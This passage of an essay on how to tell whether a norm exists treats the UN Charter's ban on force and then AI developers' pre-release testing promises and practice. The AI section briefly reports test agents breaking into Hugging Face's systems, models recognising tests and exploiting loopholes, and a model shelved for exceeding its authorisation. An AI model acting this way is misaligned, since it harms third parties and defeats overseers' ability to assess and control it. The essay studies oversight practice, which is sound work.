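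Louis Henkin, another American international lawyer, replied in 1971 that Franck had declared the ban dead too early. Henkin agreed that the ban was seriously weakened, but thought Article 2(4) had been a norm of behaviour and had deterred violations.

Part of their disagreement is about what to count. The UN has 193 members, which make 18,528 pairs of states. Suppose that in some year governments use force unlawfully in 20 of these pairs. The ban then holds in 99.9% of them, which would be an excellent record for any rule. But in most pairs neither government has ever wanted to attack the other. If governments seriously considered an attack in only 50 pairs and went ahead in 20, they broke the ban in 40% of the cases where it could have restrained them.

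The Commission's guidance supports the second way of counting. Abstaining from something counts as practice only if it is deliberate, and the states whose practice matters should include those that had an opportunity to apply the rule. The fact that Bolivia has never invaded Iceland therefore counts for very little. Henkin's case depends on the other 30 pairs, in which governments considered attacking and didn't, and on the ban having contributed to those decisions. Such cases are hard to find, since governments seldom announce that they have decided against a war. Governments may also have conformed to the ban without following it, because they feared losing or feared nuclear weapons.

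The breaches Franck saw were easier to observe than most of the restraint Henkin had in mind. The record therefore makes states look less compliant with the ban than they are, though nobody can say by how much.

### The judgment in Nicaragua v. United States

The International Court of Justice took up the question in 1986, in a case Nicaragua had brought against the United States for mining its ports and supporting rebels. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation that excluded disputes under multilateral treaties, including the UN Charter. So the Court could judge the use of force only if the ban was also customary law.

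American lawyers argued that the customary ban and the Charter's ban were identical, so the Court couldn't apply one without the other. The Court replied that two rules with the same content can exist separately. By then both countries had said that the ban was part of customary law, but the Court thought it still had to satisfy itself that practice confirmed what states professed to believe.

Its test for practice, in paragraph 186 of the judgment, has three steps:

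1. States need not conform perfectly. It is enough that their conduct is, in general, consistent with the rule.
2. When a state acts inconsistently with the rule, states should generally have treated the act as a breach, and not as a sign that they recognise a new rule.
3. If a state does something that seems to break the rule, but defends itself by claiming an exception that the rule contains, its attitude confirms the rule. This is so whether or not the exception really covers what it did.

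Without the first step, a single breach would abolish a customary rule, so no state could remain in breach of it for long. The second step deals with a problem peculiar to custom. States make customary law partly by what they do, so an act that departs from the old rule might be the beginning of a new one. Similarly, a guest's text message might be a lapse from the rule about thank-you notes or an instance of a rule about texts. The act alone doesn't show which it is, so the Court looks at how states responded to it.

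The United States told the Court that it had acted in collective self-defence, meaning the defence of another state against an armed attack. It would not have needed this justification if it had thought that states were free to use force whenever they liked. Similarly, a guest who says her thank-you note got lost in the post accepts that she owed one.

The Court distinguished this kind of defence from a claim to a new exception. If a state relies on a right that no state has claimed before, and other states share the claim in principle, the law may begin to change. American officials had also justified intervening in other countries by citing those countries' ideology, armaments or foreign policy. The Court regarded these justifications as statements of policy, because the United States had never said that international law gave it a right to intervene on such grounds.

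This is a sensible way to find out what states claim the law is, but a poor guide to why they act. A president who says on television that he won't tolerate another communist government may be giving his real reason, even if his lawyers argue self-defence before the Court. The Court also pays less attention to conduct than its test suggests. After setting out the test, it discusses votes, declarations and official statements about force at some length, but doesn't survey how often states had refrained from using force.

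### Can an insincere excuse count?

A government may not believe its own defence. In paragraph 186, the Court says that a state's excuse need not be correct, but it doesn't say whether the state must believe it. Elsewhere in the judgment, the Court observes that a state's failure to report its action to the Security Council may suggest that the state was not convinced it was acting in self-defence. The International Law Commission says that states must act from a sense of legal right or obligation, and that political expediency isn't enough. Pleading self-defence without believing it looks like a clear case of expediency.

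But a cynical excuse can still be good evidence about everyone else. A government has little reason to invent an attack unless it expects other governments, or its own voters, to object to a war without one. The excuse therefore shows what the government believes others think it ought to do, which is a normative expectation, even if it doesn't show whether the government itself endorses the ban. Such beliefs can be wrong. If every government were cynical but thought the others believed in the ban, the excuses would be like the notes in dinner-party circle D, which people write only because they suppose their friends would mind if they didn't.

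It is also unclear what a state's private opinion would be. The foreign minister, the generals and the legal advisers may disagree, and the official statement may be the closest thing the state has to a view. Dietrich and Spiekermann's account allows people to create a norm by expressing support they don't feel. This is easier to accept for states than for householders who paint their doors blue out of fear.

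A state's choice of excuse can also indicate whether it cares about the rule. In 2011 the German air force evacuated German citizens from Libya. Libya's government had not answered a request for permission, and Germany claimed that its silence amounted to consent. Claus Kress calls this justification somewhat shaky in *On the Principle of Non-Use of Force in Current International Law* (2019). He thinks Germany could plausibly have pleaded necessity, but only by arguing that so small an operation fell below the threshold for a use of force. Germany may have preferred not to suggest that the ban has such a threshold. If so, it chose a weaker excuse to avoid loosening the rule, which a government that cared only about escaping blame would be unlikely to do.

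A more troubling possibility is that states have a norm of giving legal reasons for using force but no norm against using it, just as scientists may have a norm of declaring their data available but no norm of sharing them. In that case, any government that pleaded self-defence would have done everything other states expected of it.

The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 counts against the view that states demand only a legal reason for using force. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, notes that Russia tried to justify the invasion under the Charter. After Russia vetoed a resolution in the Security Council, the matter went to the General Assembly, where, O'Connell (2025) reports, 141 of the 193 members voted to deplore Russia's aggression as a violation of Article 2(4). Such a vote demands little of a state, and some of the 141 had used force unlawfully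 themselves. But Russia had given a legal reason, so if that were all these states demanded, they would have had nothing to deplore.

Paragraph 186 is less convincing when states stretch an exception little by little. The TRT World Research Centre's *The War on Iran and the Unravelling of Legal Order* (2026) argues that states increasingly invoke self-defence to legitimise preventive wars, and that an exception meant to preserve the legal order may erode it from within. If every attacker claimed self-defence, and other states gradually came to accept the claim against any country that might become dangerous within ten years, each war would confirm the ban under the Court's third step. But after enough of these wars, the ban would forbid almost nothing that a government would want to do.

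The Court answers part of this by saying that a new exception changes the law only if other states share it. However, when an attacker claims an exception, stretching it looks the same as wrongly applying the old one. The excuse shows that the attacker recognises some rule, but only the other states' replies can show which one.

### Denial and secrecy

The Commission thinks breaches do less harm to a practice when the state denies the violation or expresses support for the rule. Conduct doesn't count as practice until other states know about it, so an attack can't weaken the customary ban while it remains secret.

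Secrecy is less clearly evidence for the ban. The Moldovan swimmers hide what they do because the others would blame them. Governments also hide military operations to surprise the enemy or avoid retaliation, and they would do so even if no norm existed. The United States gave no warning of the mines in and around Nicaragua's ports. If it aimed to keep ships away, a warning might not have defeated that aim, so Washington may have kept silent to avoid blame, but it may also have wanted to avoid a wider war.

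Continued silence after an operation has come to light is somewhat better evidence, since it is no longer needed to preserve surprise. The public learned in 2010 of Stuxnet, a computer worm used against Iran's nuclear facilities. Kress mentions unconfirmed reports that the United States and Israel were behind it. Whoever was responsible could still have kept silent more from fear of Iran's revenge than of anyone's disapproval. An excuse is more informative than a secret because it shows which rule the speaker is trying to satisfy.

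### How much breach is too much?

Neither the Court nor the Commission gives a figure for how much practice is enough. The Court asks for conduct that is consistent with the rule "in general", and the Commission for practice that is "virtually or substantially uniform". According to the Commission, the amount needed depends on the context, including how often the occasion for the practice arises. If states' conduct varies so much that it has no pattern, there is no customary rule. In an earlier case about fishing waters, for example, the Court found that a ten-mile limit for certain boundaries wasn't general law because some states used it and others used a different limit.

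Suppose that every state invaded a neighbour once a year and pleaded self-defence, and that every other state, including the invader's allies, condemned each invasion. The second and third steps of paragraph 186 would hold, but the first would fail. The Court would presumably say that the ban was not customary law, because states' practice must confirm their belief in the rule.

The Commission complicates this answer a little by accepting that practice may sometimes consist entirely of verbal acts, such as diplomatic protests. In the imaginary world, the protests would be extremely regular. But they would be evidence of both elements at once, and the Commission wants lawyers to establish each element separately, even when they use the same material for both. It also expects them to consider all of a state's available practice, and the yearly invasions would surely outweigh the yearly speeches.

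Someone who thinks norms consist of attitudes would say that these states had a norm against invading one another, even if they had no customary law against it. The states would be like Moldovans who, contrary to expectation, went on condemning after the pool turned purple what they all did.

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the law professor Michael Glennon wrote in the *New York Times* that states had violated the ban so often over the previous decades that it no longer bound them, and that attacking Iraq without the Security Council's approval would therefore not be unlawful. Marcelo Kohen, in *Is the U.S. Practice of Using Force Changing International Law?*, replied that this was a radical assertion with no solid foundation in legal reasoning. By the Court's test, Glennon would also have to show that states had stopped regarding these violations as breaches.

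The same objection applies to Franck's 1970 article if we read it as a claim about law. But Franck was also asking whether the ban controlled what states did, and a rule that governments invoke constantly and obey only when it suits them doesn't control much. Henkin's claim that the ban had deterred some wars answers this better than anything in paragraph 186.

### Disputes over application and over validity

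What governments say about a rule can also show how the rule is likely to change. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguish disputes about a norm's application (whether it covers a situation and what it requires there) from disputes about its validity (whether anyone should have the norm at all). A guest who asks whether she owes a thank-you note after a barbecue is questioning the norm's application, while one who calls thank-you notes a waste of paper is questioning its validity.

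Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that disputes over how a norm applies are normal and often strengthen the norm by making it more specific. They found this in debates over the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states should help protect a population from mass atrocities. By contrast, disputes about the ban on commercial whaling shifted from how the ban applied to whether it was valid, and the norm weakened. They suggest that even breaking the ban on torture might strengthen it if the government that tortures claims a valid exemption or other states condemn the breach.

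They don't think words are enough, however. On their account, a norm is stable as long as those it addresses both call non-compliance a breach and comply at a comparatively high level. It erodes when breaches become widespread and people no longer describe them as breaches. Constant non-compliance will eventually destroy a norm's validity, because people lose trust in the obligation.

A later book, *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023), supports the distinction with six case studies. Norms tended to weaken when challengers disputed their validity, and to remain robust when the disputes were about how to apply them and didn't become permanent. In the four contemporary cases, challengers turned against a norm's validity because they thought international institutions treated them unfairly. In the two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade, the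 challengers' relative power mattered instead. Six cases are few, and contestation is only one possible cause of a norm's weakening. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion* (Lesch and Zimmermann, 2025) also reviews explanations based on power, stigma and precedent.

The condition about permanence raises a puzzle, because Kress says that states have disputed the scope of the ban on force for as long as it has existed. Perhaps the ban has survived because the subject of the dispute keeps changing, and a series of disputes that people settle or abandon is probably less damaging than one that never ends. During the Cold War, some argued that the ban applied only if the Security Council did its job, or that it didn't cover force used for good ends. Kress reports that people now seldom make either argument, and that newer disputes concern matters like cyber operations.

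It can be hard to tell which kind of dispute a government is having. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Soviet foreign minister told the General Assembly that socialist countries had their own principles of mutual relations, based on "fraternal assistance". This sounds like a claim about application, since it leaves the ban intact outside the socialist bloc. But if any group of states could exempt its own members, the ban would no longer protect small countries from the neighbours most likely to invade them.

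Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* takes a more hopeful view of validity disputes. It argues that states that reject a norm almost always explain why, and that by doing so they confirm that the norm exists and help to fix its meaning. That seems too generous. Someone who explains why nobody should write thank-you notes shows that she has heard of the rule, and perhaps that others still hold it, but she doesn't help to keep it in force. If both excuses and rejections confirm a norm, it is hard to see what a state could say that would count against it.

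### Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. On 28 February, it joined Israel in striking Iran. The two governments called the strikes pre-emptive, and DW reports that their grounds included restricting Iran's missile programme and ending its support for terrorist groups. Critics replied that neither ground falls within the UN Charter's exceptions.

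Rouven Diekjobst's *Comparing Iraq and Venezuela* (2026) treats both the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the attack on Venezuela as grave violations of the ban, but argues that the attackers' justifications and other states' reactions show that international law has lost its "discursive power". He fears that governments may forget the ban altogether. He looks at the right evidence, since paragraph 186 depends on excuses and reactions. But both attacks were American, so part of the change may be in how one government talks.

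The change also began earlier. Kress wrote in 2019 that the United States had made no serious attempt to justify its strikes on Syria the year before, and that Turkey had offered only brief factual assertions to justify its operation there. He still thought it wrong to declare the ban dead. A large majority in the General Assembly had condemned Russia's use of force in Crimea, and in 2018 the International Criminal Court had gained jurisdiction over the crime of aggression. The 2022 vote on Ukraine supports his view, though it concerned Russia, not the United States.

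The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026) describes the use of force against Venezuela and Iran as part of a deliberate American policy of treating the ban as optional. If that is right, the United States may no longer accept the rule, and few states have more opportunities to break it. But a single state can't repeal the ban by ignoring it, because under the Court's reasoning other states would also have to accept that states may use force this way.

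Several prominent condemnations are weaker evidence of what governments accept than they seem. UN special rapporteurs called the intervention in Venezuela a "grave" and "deliberate" breach of Article 2(4), and the Secretary-General warned that the rule of law was giving way around the world. But the rapporteurs are independent experts, and the Commission counts only the practice of states and, in certain cases, international organisations. Legal scholars' opinions don't show what governments accept either, though they may prompt governments to speak.

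Silence is also hard to interpret. According to the Commission, a state's failure to react can be evidence that it accepts a practice as lawful if it knew of the practice, had the time and ability to respond, and faced circumstances that called for a response. The state must also not have been silent for reasons unrelated to the law. An ally that relies on American troops for its defence has an obvious reason of that kind, so we can't infer from its silence that it thinks the United States acted lawfully. Its silence still deprives the norm of one of the reminders that, on Dietrich and Spiekermann's account, norms need to survive.

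Selective condemnation raises a different problem, because it leaves unclear which norm a government holds. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Whither International Law After Iran and Venezuela?* (2026) argues that defenders of the law must confront the double standards at the heart of the post-1945 order and cannot rely on doctrinal arguments alone. Governments that denounce their rivals' invasions and overlook their friends' may be breaking a norm of impartial criticism, or they may hold a narrower norm than the one they state, which forbids force only to the other side. Their reactions to an ally's attack would help to show which. A government that speaks vaguely about restraint and the importance of the Charter probably still thinks that the ban applies to its friends, whereas one that shows no embarrassment probably doesn't.

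The events of a few months are unlikely to have settled the matter. The Commission sets no minimum period for a new customary rule to form, but it denies that one can form instantly. States would also have to accept a new freedom to use force, as well as exercise it. The ban would have disappeared, as Western Europe's short-hair norm did, if one government accused another of violating Article 2(4) and nobody, including the accused, thought the charge worth denying.

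## Testing AI models before release: what developers have promised and done

Companies that develop large AI models often test them before release to see whether they could, for instance, break into a company's network with little human assistance or help a novice make a biological weapon. Outsiders know about these tests mainly from what developers choose to publish, whereas other states usually know when a government has used force. Even so, the evidence is sufficient to show that developers follow some rules about testing much more regularly than others.

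### Five rules in one phrase

"Test before release" can stand for at least five rules about what a developer should do with a new model:

1. *Internal tests*: test the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.
2. *Publication*: publish the results by the day of release.
3. *Outside access*: let independent evaluators test the model before release.
4. *Internal use*: test the model before the company's own staff put it to work.
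5. *Holding back*: don't release a model that fails its tests.

A developer that tests a model thoroughly, publishes nothing and releases the model whatever the results follows the rule about internal testing but breaks the rules about publishing results and holding back models that fail. The rules about testing, publishing and giving outsiders access apply to every release, but the rule about holding back applies only when a model fails, so a developer whose models always pass has never had to follow it.

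Internal use needs its own rule because a model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026, for example, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group, investigated the attack and describes it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

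### What developers have promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024. The first commitment was to red-team their models, which means having both company staff and outsiders attack them to find weaknesses. The companies promised that this testing would cover risks such as chemical and biological weapons and hacking. They also promised to publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety evaluations.

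*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. A company catching up with its rivals could therefore release an untested model without breaking its commitment. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

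At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers pledged to write safety frameworks, which explain how they will evaluate and manage severe risks. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts twelve developers that have published one. A typical framework lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, commits the developer to testing for them internally, and states what the developer must do if a model has them. This only partly commits developers to withholding dangerous models from the public, since the required response may be to add safeguards instead.

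The latest pledge is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it too, and appoint a committee of independent board members to oversee the auditors' reports.

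This pledge is more elaborate than the one from 2023 but, going by that description, it promises less about testing before release. The auditor examines the company's controls, not necessarily the model, and doesn't have to finish before the model is released. The auditor's reports go to the board, not the public. The document sets no detailed standard for what auditors must test.

President Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding". It creates no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising it. But the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* reports a suggestion that, because the companies made their promises publicly, the Federal Trade Commission could punish those that break them.

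### How well companies kept the 2023 pledges

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 criteria, each taken word for word from the text. On each criterion, each of the 16 companies got one point if they found adequate evidence that it had done what was required, and none if they didn't. They used only what the companies themselves had disclosed by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports.

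The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

The overall scores are a poor measure of testing, because only five of the 30 points concern it: internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, the range of risks the red-teaming covers, reporting safety evaluations, and reporting the adversarial tests that informed the decision to release a model. Most of the others concern things like watermarks, privacy and education. If all points count equally, a company that missed all five testing points and met every other one would score 83%, the same as OpenAI.

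A zero may also mean that a company kept a promise without publishing evidence of it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, companies had not promised to publish such evidence, so one that red-teamed its models without disclosing it would get no points for doing so. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies published than of what they tested internally. It also covers companies such as Palantir and Salesforce, which are not known mainly for developing the most powerful models.

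### Which developers count

To measure conformity, we need to decide which developers to count. We could count those that signed the pledges, but the lists differ. Of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, only Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the Joint Commitment three years later, and Nvidia is better known for its chips than for its models.

Another possible population is the companies with the most capable models. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates nine companies chosen roughly on this basis. Five are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three are Chinese (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai), and one is European (Mistral). The institute wanted at least one company from each of three continents, and it kept DeepSeek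 even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time. These nine are a reasonable starting population, but the choice of companies affects the results.

Smaller developers may not know what the large ones have agreed to. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss regulation. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller developers objected to the secrecy. A developer that doesn't know a rule can conform to it only by accident. It would therefore make more sense to count smaller developers when asking whether most conform to a public rule, such as publishing test results, than when the rule was agreed in private.

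In China, national regulations require security assessments before some AI services launch, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. But according to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule explicitly addresses severe risks from the most advanced models. A Chinese company could therefore truthfully say that it tests its models before release but be referring to tests for other risks. The institute also suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises partly because they look to government standards, including drafts.

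There is a stronger reason to include developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that finds a danger after release can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not copies that others have downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters at least as much for open-weight models, even if their developers have never promised to do it.

### Internal tests and published results

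The Future of Life Institute looked for reports of tests for dangerous capabilities on one recent model from each company, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows which kinds of test each company reported.

| Company and model | Biological or chemical weapons | Hacking | Automating AI research | Deception or other misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
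| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | A score, but not as a risk assessment | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | No |

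All five American companies reported tests for dangerous abilities, and the other four reported essentially none, though the institute credits Alibaba with disclosing more about its models' misalignment than its Chinese peers did. Reporting such tests is a regular practice among the American five, which make up 56% of the nine companies. If we added 20 smaller developers that published nothing, the share would fall to 5 out of 29, or 17%. If we counted users instead of companies, it might well be higher than 56%, because the American five include the makers of some of the most widely used models.

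Conformity to the rule about running internal tests must be at least as common as conformity to the rule about publishing results, since a company can't honestly publish results of tests it never ran. It may be more common, because outsiders couldn't tell if DeepSeek had tested V4 and said nothing. Z.ai appears to have run some safety tests on GLM-5, because the institute records that the company released the same version that went through the final round of testing.

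The tests vary widely. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine experts in biology and two in chemistry try to get the model's help with known weapons. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI built 15 simulated networks and checked whether the model could carry out an attack from start to finish. xAI's hacking tests for Grok 4.1 consisted of two existing sets of questions and challenges.

The number of companies that conform therefore depends on how demanding the rule is. An uplift trial, one of the most informative tests, compares how well people do at a dangerous task with and without the model's help. None of the nine companies reported an uplift trial for the model in the table, although Anthropic had run one for the previous version of Opus and a separate laboratory had tested an earlier Gemini model. If the rule required an uplift trial before every release, apparently none of the nine would be conforming to it.

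It is also unclear how much a model can change after its tests before it counts as untested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the versions they had tested in the final round. Google DeepMind modified Gemini 3.1 Pro afterwards and described the changes. It also referred readers to its report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, for many details of its tests.

The evidence is weaker on when developers published their test results. The institute's comparison covers what companies reported, not whether they reported it by the day of release. It would not distinguish a developer that published on time from one that published a month late, even though people would have spent that month using the model without knowing what the tests had found.

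The Future of Life Institute's grades for risk assessment have mostly gone down. Of the eight companies that also appeared in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), six received a lower grade in the summer, Google DeepMind's stayed the same, and only Meta's improved. Anthropic and OpenAI both went from B to C+. The lower grades don't show that these companies tested less, because the grades also cover things such as rewards for people who report security flaws, and the experts on the panel decide for themselves how much each item counts.

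Tests can also miss dangers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Some tests have also become too easy. Anthropic reported that the latest models solve nearly all of a common kind of hacking challenge, so high scores no longer distinguish one model from another. A developer can therefore follow the rule about internal tests exactly and still learn less from them each year.

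### Outside evaluators

The leading American developers seem to give outsiders access to their models regularly. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 includes results from SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. OpenAI gave some of these evaluators versions of the model that refused fewer requests, so that refusals would hide less of what it could do. The British institute also tested Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in a simulated attack on a corporate network, and Google DeepMind reported that outside evaluators had tested its model for several kinds of risk.

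On 5 May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the center evaluate models before public release, and developers may give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have had similar agreements since 2024 and have since renegotiated them. The five companies with agreements do not include Meta or any of the index's Chinese or European companies.

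An agreement shows that a developer is willing to give the government access, but not that the government has tested every model released since. A list of evaluators doesn't show how much testing they could do, because outside access can mean anything from asking a model questions for two days to using an unrestricted version for two months. Evaluators may also depend on the developer for money, so the Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial ties to the organisations that test their models.

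Outside evaluators fairly regularly get access to the main models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and xAI has at least an agreement that would allow it. Outside access is less settled than publication, though, because the public knows little about which models each evaluator didn't see.

### Internal use

The Future of Life Institute left internal use out of its comparison of dangerous-ability tests because companies disclose too little about it. The available information doesn't suggest that companies routinely test models before using them internally. The institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than after", which suggests that the reviewers think at least some of OpenAI's evaluations have come too late.

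Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.7 relied partly on internal use. To decide whether the model could automate AI research, the company considered staff reports from their daily work, along with a measure of how fast its models were improving. Those reports would have been difficult to collect before anyone at the company had used the model for real work. Anthropic may still have tested the model for weapons and hacking risks first. A sensible version of the rule would probably require those tests before most staff get access, while allowing a small group to try the model.

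Some companies have begun to address internal deployment in their frameworks, including Google DeepMind in its latest version. But these frameworks only describe what companies plan to do, and so little is published about what happens between training and release that nobody outside the companies can estimate how often they test models before deploying them internally.

### Holding a model back

Developers seldom withhold a model that crosses a danger threshold. When Meta tested Muse Spark without safeguards, the model met the company's own threshold for "high risk" in chemical and biological weapons. Meta added safeguards, judged that the remaining risk was moderate or lower, and released the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did something similar in 2025, after tests couldn't rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

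Whether these companies kept the rule depends on what counts as failure. If a model fails when tests can't show that it lacks a dangerous ability, developers have repeatedly released models that failed. If it fails only when safeguards can't reduce the risk enough, developers seem to have kept the rule, at least by their own assessments. The second reading fits the frameworks better. It is also more practical, because almost any capable model could do harm without safeguards, but it leaves developers to judge whether their own safeguards are good enough.

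The clearest recent case of a developer holding back a model because of test results is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October 2026. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, and OpenAI shelved the release, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI might have been able to add more safeguards, but it evidently did not think it could rely on them in time.

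This single decision doesn't show why OpenAI conformed. A model that goes beyond its instructions is dangerous, but it is also a bad product, and a company might shelve it to avoid angering customers. A shelved model may also be released later. Still, the case counts against the view that commercial pressure always overrides test results.

Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos system, which had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. In June 2026 the company publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, but within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. Unlike the restriction on Mythos, the suspension is not evidence about Anthropic's own practice, because the company was obeying the government.

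Developers may have abandoned other dangerous models without anyone outside hearing about it. They publish test reports when they release a model, so almost all the published reports cover models that passed, with or without safeguards. A company that abandons a model has little reason to announce it. Henkin faced the same problem with the wars that the ban on force may have prevented. A company that ignored a bad result would also be unlikely to disclose it.

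Without knowing how many models failed, we can't calculate how often developers hold back the ones that do. Their arrangements for holding models back also look weak. The Future of Life Institute finds that xAI has no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. These arrangements make it easier for a company to release a model that failed, though they don't prove that it would.

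### When developers rewrite their promises

A developer can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of the safety frameworks and found that 75% of the substantive changes weakened or removed a commitment. This figure may be slightly too high, because Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another.

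Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn about each change. For 30% of the changes, the account didn't mention even the general kind of commitment affected. For another 34%, it mentioned the commitment or its kind but not what had changed or in which direction. A change from promising tests every four months to promising them every six would fall in this second group if the developer announced only that it had updated its testing schedule. Zhu calls both groups silent on a strict standard, for a total of 64% of the changes. The share was 70% among weakenings and 52% among strengthenings.

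Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every recent revision of its main policy, showing each change in the text, while xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. The figures should be treated with some caution. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, did the first round of coding. Repeated runs mostly agreed, but no one other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The study also measures changes to documents, not what developers did when they tested their models.

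But the changes affect what counts as conformity. If a developer deletes a promised test from its framework in March and releases a model without that test in April, it has kept every promise then in force, but the release would count as a breach of the previous year's framework. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits. Their later conduct may therefore match their promises better only because they have promised less.

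### What the law now requires

Parts of these rules have become law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to evaluate models for serious risks using at least state-of-the-art methods. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must also keep a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office.

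California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors call these the three strongest state laws of their kind. California's law already applies, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Mondaq, April 2026). According to the Future of Life Institute, all three require large developers to summarise publicly their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and to state how far outside evaluators took part, no later than the release of a new frontier model.

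These provisions require almost exactly what the rule about publication requires. They support internal tests less directly, because a developer only has to summarise the assessments that its own framework calls for. They don't require a developer to hold back a model that fails, or to give outsiders access. A developer could comply by reporting that no outsiders took part, though Illinois separately requires independent audits.

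Because what a company has to report depends on its own framework, it could reduce its reporting by revising the framework. California requires it to publish the new version within thirty days of a material change and to justify the change. But Zhu points out that the law doesn't require a list of what changed. A developer could plausibly justify the revision as a whole, and readers might still not notice that a test had been removed.

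Once the law requires developers to do something, their compliance is weak evidence of a social norm among them. A company may publish its test results because it thinks it owes them to the public, because other developers publish theirs, or only to avoid a penalty, and the report could look the same in each case. The International Law Commission is similarly wary of treating a state's compliance with a treaty as evidence of custom. The same doubt arises when scientists include data statements only where editors require them.

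Legal compulsion isn't evidence against a norm either. Theft is illegal, but people also have an informal norm against it, and would probably keep condemning thieves for a while if parliament repealed the law. To find out whether developers have a norm of publishing, it would help to look at what they did before the law required it, what they publish beyond the legal minimum, and what they do where no such law applies.

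Developers' conduct before the state laws is better evidence. Wang and colleagues found that leading developers had already met many of their White House commitments by the end of 2024, when they had no duties under these laws. That conduct still isn't entirely free of legal pressure, because companies can act early when they expect a law. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

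Outside access before release may be a better place to look for a norm, since the state laws largely let developers decide whether to give it. But the government can apply pressure without passing a law. The American testing agreements of May 2026 came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering requiring advance clearance for new models, so some of the companies may have signed in the hope of avoiding that requirement.

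## Testing AI models before release: is it a norm among developers?

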